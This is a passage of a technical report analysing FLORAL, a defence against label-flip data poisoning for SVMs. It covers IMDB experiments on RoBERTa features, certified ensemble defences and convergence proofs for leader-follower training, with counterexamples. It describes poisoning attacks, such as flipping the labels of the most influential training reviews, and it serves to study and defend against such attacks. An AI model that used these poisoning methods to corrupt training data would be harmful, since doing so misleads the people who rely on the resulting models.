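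With fewer flips, FLORAL is not always the most accurate method. Against 5% LFA flips on Moon, the ordinary SVM reached 96.7% and FLORAL 95.4%. Against 10% alfa flips, LS-SVM reached 95.4% and FLORAL 90.2%. Bal and colleagues count LS-SVM's 88.1% on clean Moon data against it, but it was probably badly tuned for clean data, since it did better with 10% of labels flipped than with none.

### Movie reviews and the source of the features

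The largest experiment uses IMDB movie reviews, which a classifier has to sort into positive and negative. Bal and colleagues trained on 20,000 reviews. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on the reviews, and used its last layer to turn each review into 768 numbers. FLORAL and the other SVM methods trained on these numbers. To choose which labels to flip, Bal and colleagues took the reviews with the most influence on a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on clean labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned RoBERTa directly on the poisoned labels. The final accuracies were:

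| Flipped labels | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | 91.1% | 91.1% |
| 10% | 90.4% | 90.4% | 90.3% |
| 25% | 89.0% | 88.9% | 86.1% |
| 30% | 88.0% | 87.9% | 83.6% |
| 35% | 87.1% | 86.6% | 80.5% |
| 40% | 86.4% | 85.8% | 77.2% |

With 40% of labels flipped, FLORAL beats fine-tuned RoBERTa by 9.2 percentage points, but the ordinary SVM already accounts for 8.7 of them. FLORAL's own contribution is about half a point, or 130 of the 25,000 test reviews. With 30% flipped it is a tenth of a point. K-LID ended at 85.9% in the hardest setting, which is also close to FLORAL. These are averages over five runs, and the table of results gives no spread, so it is hard to tell how reliable such small differences are. (The published peak accuracy of the ordinary SVM at 40% is slightly lower than its final accuracy, so at least one of the two figures is wrong.)

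The large gap between RoBERTa and the SVMs may have little to do with SVMs, depending on which labels Bal and colleagues used to fine-tune the model that supplied the features. They don't state this plainly, but they seem more likely to have used clean labels, since they describe fine-tuning on the reviews and extracting features before they turn to the poisoned versions. The scores also suggest clean labels. It would be surprising, though not impossible, for an ordinary SVM to reach 85.8% on features from a model that itself reached only 77.2%.

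If RoBERTa was fine-tuned on clean labels, its features already reflected the correct labels for all 20,000 training reviews. The SVMs would then have started with features that separated good reviews from bad ones, while the RoBERTa classifier had to learn from poisoned labels alone. A real defender with a poisoned training set would not have those features. The comparison between FLORAL and the ordinary SVM is still fair because both used the same features, but it applies only to defenders who already have features they can trust. Repeating the experiment with RoBERTa's features from before fine-tuning would show how much the clean labels affected the results.

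### A guarantee instead of practice

Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, cite FLORAL as an example of adversarial training. They write that such defences often rely on heuristics and have failed against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. The works they cite for these failures are from 2022 or earlier, so none tested FLORAL. The criticism is still a reasonable warning, because the attackers in FLORAL's experiments chose their flips without accounting for its training procedure.

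An alternative is to certify a number of label flips that provably cannot change the prediction for a given test input. One way is to split the training data into separate parts, train a classifier on each, and let them vote. The split must not depend on the labels, so that each flip affects only one classifier. Suppose ten classifiers vote 8 to 2, and a tie would go to the current winner. An attacker has to change four votes to reverse the result, so the prediction is safe against three flips even if each one changes a vote.

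That assumption is usually too pessimistic. If the defender can show that changing any of these votes takes at least five flips, the attacker needs at least 20, and the prediction is safe against 19. Mohgaonkar and colleagues compute this minimum number of flips per vote exactly for very wide neural networks, which behave like SVMs or other kernel methods in the limit of infinite width. On CIFAR-10, the median number of flips withstood across test images was up to 26.5% higher with ten parts and these minimums than with 1,000 parts without them.

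These ensembles can also avoid the doubt about the IMDB features. The defender can learn features from the inputs alone, so label flips cannot affect them.

Bal and colleagues compared FLORAL with one certified method, randomised smoothing, which trains linear classifiers on randomly altered labels. On MNIST with 25% of labels flipped, the best smoothing setting reached 70.6% accuracy, against 83.0% for FLORAL. On Moon, smoothing reached at most 55.7% even with clean labels, barely better than guessing, so the Moon results are weak evidence about robustness.

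A defender could combine the two approaches by training a separate FLORAL model on each part of the data with fixed random seeds, because the simple voting guarantee holds for any classifier whose training is repeatable. The stronger guarantee would require a proof of how many label flips it takes to change a FLORAL model's prediction, but the exact method of Mohgaonkar and colleagues covers only standard training.

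## Whether label-flip training settles down

Bal and colleagues prove that FLORAL converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium, and that under a much stronger condition it converges from any starting point. Both proofs assume that the equilibrium exists and that the attacker has only one best response there and doesn't choose flips at random. The counterexamples and the repaired proof below are this report's own unless the text names another source.

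By an equilibrium they mean dual variables $\hat\lambda$ and labels $\hat y$ that reproduce each other. An attacker who sees $\hat\lambda$ chooses $\hat y$, and a projected gradient step on those labels returns $\hat\lambda$:

$$\hat y = \text{flip}(\hat\lambda), \qquad \hat\lambda = \text{proj}_{S(\hat y)}\big(\hat\lambda - \eta(\hat Q\hat\lambda - \mathbb{1})\big)$$

Here $S(\hat y)$ is the set of dual variables that the labels allow, and $\hat Q$ is the kernel matrix with the signs of $\hat y$ applied. The paper calls this pair a Stackelberg equilibrium, but the equations only describe a fixed point of alternating training.

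The local theorem applies to small enough step sizes. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a $\delta > 0$ such that if every dual variable starts within $\delta$ of its value in $\hat\lambda$, they all stay within $\varepsilon$ of those values and converge to them.

### Why the flips should stop

The proof measures distance by the largest error in any single dual variable, written $\|\cdot\|_\infty$. Two lemmas together give

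$$\|\lambda_t - \hat\lambda\|_\infty \le \kappa_\lambda \|\lambda_{t-1} - \hat\lambda\|_\infty + (\kappa_y + \kappa_y')\|y_t - \hat y\|_\infty$$

The constant $\kappa_\lambda$ limits how much of the old error remains after a round with unchanged labels. The other two constants limit the effect of wrong labels, $\kappa_y$ through the projection and $\kappa_y'$ through the gradient.

Let $\delta'$ be half the gap between the $k$th and $(k+1)$th largest entries of $\hat\lambda$. If every dual variable is within $\delta'$ of its equilibrium value, the same $k$ points still have the largest dual variables, so the attacker flips the same labels as at the equilibrium and the last term disappears. With $\kappa_\lambda < 1$, the error then shrinks in every round, so the labels never change again, and the rest of the training is ordinary projected gradient descent on a fixed SVM problem.

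The idea is sound, but this neighbourhood never includes FLORAL's starting point. All dual variables start at zero, and the largest entry of $\hat\lambda$ is at least $2\delta'$, so the initial error is too large. The local theorem therefore applies only once the iterates have come close to the equilibrium in some other way.

### Four points that never settle

The four points from the earlier one-round example have labels $(+,+,-,-)$, with the identity kernel, $C = 1$ and one flip per round. If the attacker flips point 1 and the defender trains fully on the result, the dual variables become $(1/3, 1, 1/3, 1/3)$. Point 2 has the largest dual variable, so the attacker restores point 1's label and flips point 2's instead. Training then gives $(1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$, and the attacker flips point 1 again.

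Points 3 and 4 behave the same way. Each of the four possible flips leads to exactly one trained model, and the attacker always responds to that model with a different flip. This game therefore has no fixed point, so the theorem does not apply.

Smaller steps don't stop the labels from flipping. With a step size of 0.5, the dual variables end up alternating between $(0.6, 1, 0.2, 0.2)$ and $(1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$. With a step size of 0.01, they hardly move, alternating between about $(0.990, 1, 0.005, 0.005)$ and $(1, 0.990, 0.005, 0.005)$, but the labels still change every round.

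As the step size shrinks, both models in the cycle approach $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, which solves the bilevel problem. If the attacker flips point 1, the equality constraint requires $\lambda_2 = \lambda_1 + \lambda_3 + \lambda_4$, and the attacker flips point 1 only if $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2$. Both conditions hold only if $\lambda_3 = \lambda_4 = 0$ and $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$, and the objective is then lowest at $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 1$. By symmetry, $(0, 0, 1, 1)$ is also a solution. At $(1, 1, 0, 0)$ the attacker is indifferent between points 1 and 2, but whichever one it flips, the next training step moves the model away from the solution. For example, a step of 0.5 after a flip of point 1 leads to $(0.667, 1, 0.167, 0.167)$.

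*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler example of the same problem. The paper studies models whose predictions change the data they later train on, such as credit scores that applicants try to game. In its example, the model predicts an outcome with a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever, although the prediction with the lowest squared error is 0.5, the point where the outcome switches.

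They also prove that retraining converges to a unique fixed point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. FLORAL's attacker breaks the last condition, because when two dual variables are nearly tied, an arbitrarily small change in one can switch a label. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that fixed points can be hard to find even when the data respond continuously to the model.

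The four-point cycle shows that a fixed point need not exist, but not how often this happens with real data. In a larger data set, a point with a flipped label usually has many similar neighbours with the opposite label. This makes the point hard to fit, so its dual variable tends to stay large and the attacker's choice tends to stay the same.

### A fixed point need not be the best commitment

In a modified version of the example, points 1, 2 and 3 are positive and point 4 is negative. Points 1 and 2 have similarity 0.5, point 3 has similarity 0.3 to each of them, and point 4 has similarity 0 to all the others. $C$ is 10, and the attacker still makes one flip.

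| Flipped point | Dual variables after full training | Dual objective |
|---|---|---|
| Point 3 | (1.10, 1.10, 1.44, 0.77) | −2.21 |
| Point 1 | (2.17, 1.83, 1.22, 0.88) | −3.05 |

In both rows the flipped point has the largest dual variable, so the attacker has no reason to change the flip, and both rows are fixed points. A third fixed point has point 2 flipped. Where training starts determines which one it reaches.

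Each of these fixed points is at least locally a best commitment. If there are no ties, a small change in the dual variables leaves the attacker's labels unchanged, so near the fixed point the leader loses nothing by treating the labels as given. But a Stackelberg equilibrium requires the best commitment overall, and flipping point 3 gives a worse objective than flipping point 1. Bal and colleagues therefore prove convergence only to a local solution.

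Finding the global solution of this program would not necessarily produce a more robust classifier, because the program is biased towards labels that are hard to fit. The lower value here comes from giving opposite labels to the two most similar points.

When the follower responds smoothly, a fixed point may not be even a local optimum. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. A feature $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The model predicts heads with probability $0.5 + \theta x$, and the true probability is $0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2\theta x$. The two agree when $\theta = 0.25$, so this is a fixed point of retraining, with an expected squared error of 0.1875. But $\theta = 1/3$ has an error of only 0.1833, because more extreme predictions make the coin more predictable. In their framework, the Stackelberg equilibrium is the model with the lowest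 loss on the data it causes, which here is $\theta = 1/3$.

### Ties and random draws

The local proof assumes a gap between the $k$th and $(k+1)$th largest dual variables. A trained SVM often has no such gap, because all points at the cap $C$ tie. Breaking ties by a fixed rule, such as taking the point that comes first in the data set, only partly helps. If one of the tied variables starts slightly below the cap, say at 9.999 when the cap is 10, the order changes and the attacker may flip different labels. The short training runs in the FLORAL experiments may leave few variables at the cap, but the theorem is about where training eventually ends up, and ties are likely there.

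The published algorithm also draws its $k$ flips at random from $2k$ candidates, whereas the theorem assumes an attacker who always flips the top $k$. With random flips, a fixed point must stay fixed under every possible draw, of which there are 252 for $k = 5$ and about $10^{74}$ for $k = 125$.

The constraint $\tilde y^\top \lambda = 0$ alone makes this nearly impossible. Suppose candidate $i$ is in the current draw and candidate $j$ is not. Swapping them changes $\tilde y^\top\lambda$ by

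$$2(y_i\lambda_i - y_j\lambda_j)$$

This has to be zero for every pair of candidates, so either all $2k$ candidates have dual variables of zero, or they all have the same original label and the same dual variable. Otherwise, some draw breaks the constraint, and the projection moves the dual variables again. A smaller step size doesn't prevent this. In the first four-point example, if the model is at $(1/3, 1, 1/3, 1/3)$ and the flip switches from point 1 to point 2, the projection moves it to $(2/3, 2/3, 0, 0)$ even with a step size of zero.

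If the models keep changing, a defender could instead deploy one of them at random. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) analyses this idea for models that affect their own data. Suppose a learner trains with a no-regret method, whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, and then picks uniformly among all the models from training. No other single model would do noticeably better on the data that this mixture causes, even if small changes to a model can cause sudden changes in the data. For online gradient descent on a convex loss, the possible improvement shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds.

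Their result assumes that the set of permitted models stays the same, so it doesn't cover FLORAL, where each flip changes that set. It could apply to an SVM trained in its original form, with $w$ and $b$ as the variables and the shortfalls written as hinge losses, because the labels then appear only in the loss. Even then, the mixture would only be stable against the flips made in response to its own models, and it might not be the defender's best commitment.

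Averaging the models into one is harder to justify. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that the average of a suitable mixture is itself stable if the loss is well behaved and the data respond weakly and smoothly. FLORAL doesn't meet the smoothness condition because its attacker responds with jumps. When the defender trains fully after each flip, the average of the two models in the four-point cycle is $(2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3)$, which violates the equality constraint for all four possible flips.

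### The wrong way to measure distance

Even with a unique equilibrium and a deterministic attacker, the proof needs $\kappa_\lambda$ to be below 1. Bal and colleagues define it as

$$\kappa_\lambda = \|I - \eta (K \odot \tilde y\tilde y^\top)\|_\infty$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. For a matrix, this norm is the largest row sum of absolute values, as Habring (2026), in *Convex Optimization*, a set of lecture notes, explains. For a small step size and a kernel with ones on the diagonal, row $i$ adds up to

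$$1 - \eta\Big(1 - \sum_{j \ne i} |K_{ij}|\Big)$$

Whatever the step size, this is below 1 only if the point's similarities to all other points add up to less than 1.

For three points with pairwise similarity 0.6 and a step size of 0.5, each row of the matrix has 0.5 on the diagonal and two off-diagonal entries of size 0.3, so $\kappa_\lambda = 1.1$. With labels $(+,+,-)$, an error of $(1, -1, 1)$ in the dual variables becomes $(1.1, -0.5, 0.5)$ before projection. The largest entry grows from 1 to 1.1 in size, but the Euclidean length falls from 1.73 to 1.31.

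Almost any data set of useful size violates the row-sum condition. In the main Moon experiment, two points at distance 1 have similarity $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$, so three neighbours at that distance are enough to violate it. With 500 points, a point's average similarity to the others has to be below 0.002.

The projection lemma has a similar gap. Bal and colleagues show that changing one entry of the input moves any entry of the output by at most the same amount. But a bound in the maximum norm must cover all entries changing together. If $m$ of the dual variables are strictly between 0 and $C$, changing their input entries together can move one of these variables by up to $2 - 2/m$ times the largest input change. For $m = 4$, this factor is 1.5.

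Measuring errors by Euclidean length fixes both problems. Projection onto a convex set never increases the Euclidean distance between two points. And flipping labels changes signs in the kernel matrix but not its eigenvalues $s_1, \dots, s_n$. As long as the labels stay the same,

$$\|\lambda_t - \hat\lambda\|_2 \le q\, \|\lambda_{t-1} - \hat\lambda\|_2, \qquad q = \max_i |1 - \eta s_i|$$

The factor $q$ is below 1 if the kernel matrix is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive) and the step size is less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue. In the three-point example, the eigenvalues are 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so $q = 0.8$.

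The rest of the local proof then works. No entry of the error vector can exceed the vector's Euclidean length, so if training starts within Euclidean distance $\delta'$ of the equilibrium, the top $k$ points are the same as at equilibrium and the attacker flips the same labels. The next error is smaller, so this also holds in every later round. The local theorem is therefore correct for a deterministic attacker if an equilibrium exists, the kernel is positive definite, the step is small enough and there is no tie at the cut.

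The Euclidean bound also applies to random flips. If two training runs see the same sequence of draws, both take a projected step for the same labels in every round, so the distance between them shrinks by at least the factor $q$. As long as both runs have the same $2k$ candidates, the effect of their starting points gradually fades. Training may then settle into a stable pattern of fluctuation, though not at a single point.

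### How slow the guaranteed convergence is

The Gaussian kernel used in the experiments is positive definite when all inputs are distinct, but its smallest eigenvalues can be very small. As the kernel widens relative to the distances between points, all eigenvalues except the largest fall rapidly towards zero, according to *Spectral properties of kernel matrices in the flat limit* (2019). Duplicate inputs make at least one eigenvalue exactly zero, so the guarantee no longer holds.

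The speed depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. If the step size is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue, a theorem in *Convex Optimization* (2014) guarantees that the squared distance falls by at least a factor of $e$ over a number of rounds equal to this ratio. If the eigenvalues range from 0.001 to 100, that is 100,000 rounds.

FLORAL's step sizes, at most 0.0007, are small enough for convergence on Moon. The eigenvalues of a 500-point kernel matrix with ones on the diagonal add up to 500, so the largest is at most 500, and any step size below 0.004 is safe.

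But those steps are too small for the theorem to guarantee much progress in 500 rounds. The eigenvalues average 1, so the smallest is at most 1, and $q$ is at least 0.9993. Over 500 rounds at the full step size, the guaranteed reduction in the distance to the equilibrium is therefore at most 30%. Bal and colleagues also cut the step size to a tenth every 100 or 200 rounds, which lowers the guaranteed reduction to at most 7% or 14%, respectively. Actual progress may be faster, since the bound describes the slowest direction, but the theorem doesn't show that the models in the accuracy tables were close to an equilibrium.

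### A condition for convergence from any start

The global proposition tries to bring training into the neighbourhood where the labels stop changing. Bal and colleagues show that FLORAL converges from any start if the step size is small enough and

$$\frac{2(\kappa_y + \kappa_y')k}{1 - \kappa_\lambda} < \delta'$$

The left side bounds how far wrong labels can keep pushing the dual variables away from $\hat\lambda$. If this bound is less than half the gap at the cut, the attacker must eventually pick the right labels, and the local argument then applies.

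Suppose there are 500 points and 5 flips, with $C = 10$, and let $\kappa_\lambda$ be 0.99 for illustration. The condition becomes $1000(\kappa_y + \kappa_y') < \delta'$. The gap can't be larger than 10, so $\delta'$ is at most 5 and the two sensitivities together have to stay below 0.005. But Bal and colleagues' formula for $\kappa_y$ is

$$\kappa_y = \frac{C}{m} + |\mu|$$

where $m$ is again the number of dual variables strictly between 0 and $C$, and $\mu$ is the multiplier from the projection. Since $m$ is at most 500, $\kappa_y$ is at least 0.02. The condition therefore fails for every data set with these settings.

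Part of this comes from a loose bound. The proof bounds the labels' difference from $\hat y$ by $2k$ in the maximum norm, but labels stay between $-1$ and $+1$, so the difference is at most 2. Replacing $2k$ with 2 makes the condition five times easier to meet here, though it is still very demanding. If the 500 dual variables were spread evenly between 0 and 10, neighbouring ones would be about 0.02 apart and $\delta'$ would be about 0.01. The two sensitivities would then have to stay below 0.00005, which is 400 times smaller than the minimum of 0.02.

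Correcting the proof would also undo some of that improvement, because the formula for $\kappa_y$ measures the effect of one label. Two sets of $k$ flips can differ in as many as $2k$ labels, whose effects may add up.

Reducing the step size makes the condition harder to meet, because as $\eta$ falls, $\kappa_\lambda$ approaches 1 and the denominator approaches zero, while $C/m$ stays the same. Yet the proposition also requires a small step size. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so FLORAL may still converge from a distant start, but the proposition gives a user little reason to expect convergence on a real data set.

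### What to log

The usual stopping rule can fail to detect a cycle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the common practice of stopping when a model's weight updates fall below a threshold. In the first four-point example with a step size of 0.01, no dual variable changes by more than 0.00995 per round, so a threshold of 0.01 would indicate convergence even though the attacker switches labels every round. Reducing the step size during training makes this mistake more likely.

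A user of FLORAL should record the following in each round:

- The candidate points and the labels actually flipped. Compare the candidates with those from one round earlier, two rounds earlier and so on, since a cycle shows up as a high overlap that returns at regular intervals. Flips alone are a noisy signal, because two random draws from the same $2k$ candidates share only half their points on average.
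- The gap between the last point inside the candidate group and the first one outside it, and the number of dual variables at the cap. A gap near zero means that small changes can alter the attack.
- The largest change in any dual variable, divided by the step size. In the four-point cycle this ratio stays near 1 as the step size shrinks, whereas it should approach zero at a true fixed point.
- How far the projection moves the dual variables after the labels change. This movement can continue even when the gradient steps are negligible.
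- Predictions on a fixed set of validation points. If the flips keep changing but the predictions don't, the cycle may not matter in practice.

A more direct test after training is to switch off the random draws, flip the top $k$ points, train the SVM fully on those labels, and check whether the attacker would choose the same $k$ points again. If so, the trained model is a fixed point for the deterministic attacker. In the first four-point example, the test fails every time. The test requires a proper SVM solver, since a few hundred more rounds with a tiny step size may not get close to the optimum.

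## What convergence theory proves for two-level games

The theorems about FLORAL concern one algorithm. More general results for leader-follower games depend mainly on how well behaved the follower's problem is. If the follower's best response has a simple formula, a computer can sometimes find the leader's best commitment exactly. If the best response can change discontinuously, gradient methods may have no useful point to converge to, even when both objectives are smooth. Training a neural network is close to this second case.

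### A prediction game with an exact solution

In Brückner and Scheffer's prediction game, the learner commits to a model and an adversary then changes the data. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*, solve a version in which both sides use squared errors. The learner publishes a linear predictor $w$. The adversary then moves each input $x_i$ to bring its prediction close to a target $z_i$, and pays $\gamma$ times the squared distance moved. With $\alpha = \|w\|^2/\gamma$, the prediction after the adversary's best response is

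$$\frac{w^\top x_i + \alpha z_i}{1 + \alpha}$$

This is a weighted average of the prediction without manipulation and the adversary's target. Large weights in $w$ pull the prediction towards the target because they let the adversary move it with smaller changes to the data.

Suppose there is one input, $x = 1$, with true label 1 and target 0, and $\gamma = 4$. The predictor $w = 1$ fits the unmanipulated input exactly, but outputs 0.8 after manipulation. The learner does best with $w = 2$, which would predict 2 without manipulation. Since $\alpha$ is then 1, manipulation lowers the prediction to exactly 1, the true label.

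The learner's loss is not convex. Gradient descent from $w = -3$ moves left forever and its loss never falls below 1, although $w = 2$ has a loss of 0. Wang and colleagues avoid this trap by looking for the largest provable lower bound on the loss. A number $\mu$ is a lower bound if some $\lambda$ makes

$$\|Xw + \alpha z - (1+\alpha) y\|^2 - \mu(1+\alpha)^2 + \lambda\left(\frac{\|w\|^2}{\gamma} - \alpha\right) \ge 0$$

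for every $w$ and every $\alpha$, with $\alpha$ now a free variable. The last term vanishes when $\alpha$ has its correct value, so the inequality then reduces to the claim that the loss is at least $\mu$. A theorem about quadratic functions, the S-lemma, guarantees that such a $\lambda$ exists for every valid lower bound.

The left side is quadratic in $w$ and $\alpha$, so it is never negative if a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Finding the largest $\mu$ is therefore a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which good solvers exist. An earlier method solved about 30 such programs for each game. Wang and colleagues need only one, and they simplify it to a second-order cone program, which is much faster to solve.

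The method requires a linear predictor, squared errors and a squared penalty on manipulation, so it doesn't apply to a full neural network. A defender could freeze all layers but the last and apply the method to that layer, but this assumes that the adversary can change the network's internal features freely, which differs from editing an image or text. The game describes evasion rather than poisoning, because the adversary acts after the predictor is fixed.

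### An upper bound on the damage from added points

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) bounds the damage from every poisoning attack in a large family. The attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ points to a clean set $D$ of $n$ points. The defender discards all points outside a permitted region $A$, then minimises a convex loss on the rest. Let $L(S, w)$ be the total loss of model $w$ on a data set $S$ and $\ell$ the loss on one point.

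The bound takes three steps:

1. Replace the test loss by the average loss on the clean training data. The two are close if the data set is large and the model doesn't overfit.
2. Add the loss on the poisoned points. Losses are never negative, so this can only raise the total.
3. Let the attacker choose the poison after seeing the model, which can only help the attacker.

With the model fixed, the attacker's best choice is to put every poisoned point wherever the loss is highest. For any model $w$, the worst-case loss is therefore at most

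$$U(w) = \frac{1}{n} L(D, w) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y) \in A} \ell(w; x, y)$$

This function is convex in $w$, so the defender can minimise it to get the tightest bound. The algorithm alternates between finding the worst point for the current model and adjusting the model to reduce $U$. The points it finds also form an attack, whose training loss is a lower bound on what the best attacker can achieve. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the gap between the two bounds is at most the algorithm's average regret, which shrinks as the number of poisoned points grows.

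A tight bound on the training loss can be much larger than the harm an attack can do, measured as the rise in clean loss. Suppose the defender estimates the mean of 90 clean values that average 0, using half the squared error, and the attacker adds ten values between $-5$ and 5. The defender can use the method to prove that the clean loss rises by at most 1.39. The attack that raises the training loss most puts five values at $-5$ and five at 5, but this leaves the estimate at 0 and does no harm. The most harmful attack puts all ten values at 5, which moves the estimate to 0.5 and raises the clean loss by only 0.125.

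In Steinhardt and colleagues' image experiments, the bound was much tighter because the SVM could fit the poisoned points almost perfectly, and those points added little to the training loss. The filter removed points too far from the true centre of their class. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the certified error was at most 7% for handwritten 1s and 7s, and 10% for photos of dogs and fish. The strongest attack they tried caused an error of 4%. Movie reviews were far more vulnerable, with poison equal to 3% of the data raising the error from 12% to 23%. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant words that an attacker can use without triggering the filter.

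That filter uses class centres from clean data, which a real defender does not have. When the filter estimated the centres from the poisoned data instead, an attack with 30% poison raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%. The poison shifted the estimated centres, so the filter let through points it should have removed. Because computing the bound requires clean data, Steinhardt and colleagues recommend the method for comparing defences at the design stage.

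The guarantee does not extend to neural networks. It assumes that the defender finds the model with the lowest training loss, but an attacker might steer a neural network's training into a poor local minimum. It also does not cover flips of existing labels, even for an SVM. Flipping a label removes a correctly labelled point and adds a mislabelled one, and the proof requires every clean point to remain in the training set.

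### A follower with one smooth response

If the follower's objective is strongly convex, the follower has exactly one best response, and its sensitivity to the leader's choice is $-H^{-1}M$, as before. If all curvatures in $H$ are at least $\mu$ and the matrix of mixed derivatives $M$ has norm at most $\ell$, the response moves by at most $\ell/\mu$ for each unit that the leader moves. With smooth objectives, the total gradient then also changes gradually, as gradient descent requires.

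Most theorems guarantee only that the leader will find a point where the norm of the total gradient is below some tolerance $\epsilon$. Like any stationary point, this point can still be a poor choice.

Suppose the total gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of movement. As long as the gradient is longer than $\epsilon$, a descent step of $1/L$ times the gradient lowers the objective by at least $\epsilon^2/(2L)$. If the objective can fall by at most $\Delta$ in total, the leader takes at most $2L\Delta/\epsilon^2$ such steps, which is the standard step count. With $L = \Delta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 20,000 steps, and halving $\epsilon$ quadruples it.

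Each leader step also needs a fresh estimate of the follower's response. With a strongly convex follower, every training step shrinks the error by a constant factor, so the number of steps grows only logarithmically with the accuracy required. Implicit and unrolled methods can therefore keep the $\epsilon^{-2}$ rate, up to logarithmic factors, if their gradients are exact. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity*, credit Ghadimi and Wang (2018) with the first guarantee of this kind.

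Penalty methods without second derivatives initially had a worse bound of $\epsilon^{-3}$. They need a penalty of about $1/\epsilon$, and the early analysis allowed the curvature of the penalised objective to grow with the penalty, which adds a factor of $1/\epsilon$ to the number of steps. A sharper analysis showed that the curvature relevant to the leader stays bounded, which reduced the rate to $\epsilon^{-2}$. Niu and colleagues list a later method that reaches $\epsilon^{-1.75}$.

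Noise in the gradients makes a larger difference. *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Zhang, 2023) proves a rate of $\epsilon^{-4}$ for a penalty method if only the leader's gradients are noisy, and $\epsilon^{-6}$ if the follower's are noisy too. (The paper's introduction attributes the $\epsilon^{-4}$ to noise in the follower's gradients, but the theorem and its batch-size formula show that it applies to noise in the leader's.) The rate is worse in the second case because the large penalty magnifies the noise in the follower's gradients. A defender who trains on small random batches has this kind of noise.

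The table gives the main rates and their values at $\epsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants and logarithms. The last two rows are for weaker conditions on the follower, discussed later.

| Follower's loss | Noisy gradients | Derivatives used | Rate | At $\epsilon = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | None | First or second | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | $10^4$ |
| Strongly convex | Both sides | Second | $\epsilon^{-4}$ | $10^8$ |
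| Polyak-Łojasiewicz | Both sides | First | $\epsilon^{-6}$ | $10^{12}$ |
| Uniformly convex, $p = 4$ | Both sides | Second | $\epsilon^{-14}$ | $10^{28}$ |

The constants in these bounds can matter more than the exponents. Chen and colleagues' bound without noise grows with the fourth power of the condition number $\kappa$, roughly the follower's largest curvature divided by its smallest. For a logistic regression with largest curvature 1 and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) that guarantees a curvature of only 0.0001, $\kappa$ can be 10,000 and $\kappa^4$ is $10^{16}$. With noise on both sides, the exponent of $\kappa$ rises to 12. These are worst-case bounds, and actual runs may be far quicker, so the theorems give no useful estimate of how long an attack on such a model will take.

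Regularised logistic regression satisfies the assumptions if the attacker changes features continuously. So does a neural network if the defender trains only the last layer, with weight decay. Training the whole network doesn't satisfy them, because the loss is then not convex.

Several defenders may also train on the same poisoned data, for instance when companies scrape the same websites. Niu and colleagues allow these followers to affect each other's losses, provided the game among them is strongly monotone. This condition is the analogue of strong convexity for games, and it guarantees that the followers have a single equilibrium. With $k$ followers and exact gradients, their first-order method needs about $k^2\epsilon^{-6}$ gradient evaluations, or very slightly more.

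### Weaker conditions than strong convexity

The Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition allows a non-convex loss with many minima, as long as the slope is steep wherever the loss is above its minimum:

$$\|\nabla f(w)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\big(f(w) - \min f\big)$$

Under this condition, every stationary point is a global minimum. The two-valley curve $(w^2-1)^2$ violates it, because the slope is zero at $w = 0$ but the value there is 1, above the minimum of 0. A model with more parameters than data points can satisfy it. One example is the prediction $az_1 + bz_2$ with a single target and half the squared error as the loss. The squared gradient is exactly $2\|z\|^2$ times the loss, so the condition holds with $\mu = \|z\|^2$.

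Under this type of condition, Chen and colleagues prove that a first-order penalty method still needs only about $\epsilon^{-2}$ gradient evaluations when there is no noise, improving on the previous bound of $\epsilon^{-3}$. Their proof assumes that the PL condition holds both for the follower's loss $f$ and for $f + \sigma F$ for every small $\sigma$, where $F$ is the leader's objective.

Poisoning can easily violate this. In the two-parameter model, suppose the poisoned training point has inputs $(1, 0)$ and target 1. Every model with $a = 1$ fits it perfectly, whatever the value of $b$. If the attacker wants a large error on a test point with inputs $(1, 1)$ and correct answer 0, then $F = -\tfrac12(a+b)^2$, which falls without limit as $b$ grows. So $f + \sigma F$ has no minimum for any positive $\sigma$, and the theorem doesn't apply. Weight decay would restore the minimum for small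 $\sigma$, but it would also make this loss strongly convex, so the weaker condition would no longer be needed.

Chen and colleagues cite neural-network training as a use of the PL condition. But for a poisoning attack on a network, the combined objective would have to satisfy the condition with the same $\mu$ for every poison the attacker might try, and nobody can check that for a realistic network.

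Wu and colleagues keep convexity but let the curvature fall to zero. Their uniformly convex follower satisfies

$$f(w') \ge f(w) + \nabla f(w)^\top (w' - w) + \frac{\mu}{p}\|w' - w\|^p$$

With $p = 2$ this is strong convexity, and with $p = 4$ it includes functions like $w^4$. In one of the paper's examples, the follower minimises $w^4/4 - w\sin x$, so its best response is the cube root of $\sin x$. The slope of that response is infinite at $x = 0$, because the usual formula for the slope divides by the follower's curvature, which is zero there.

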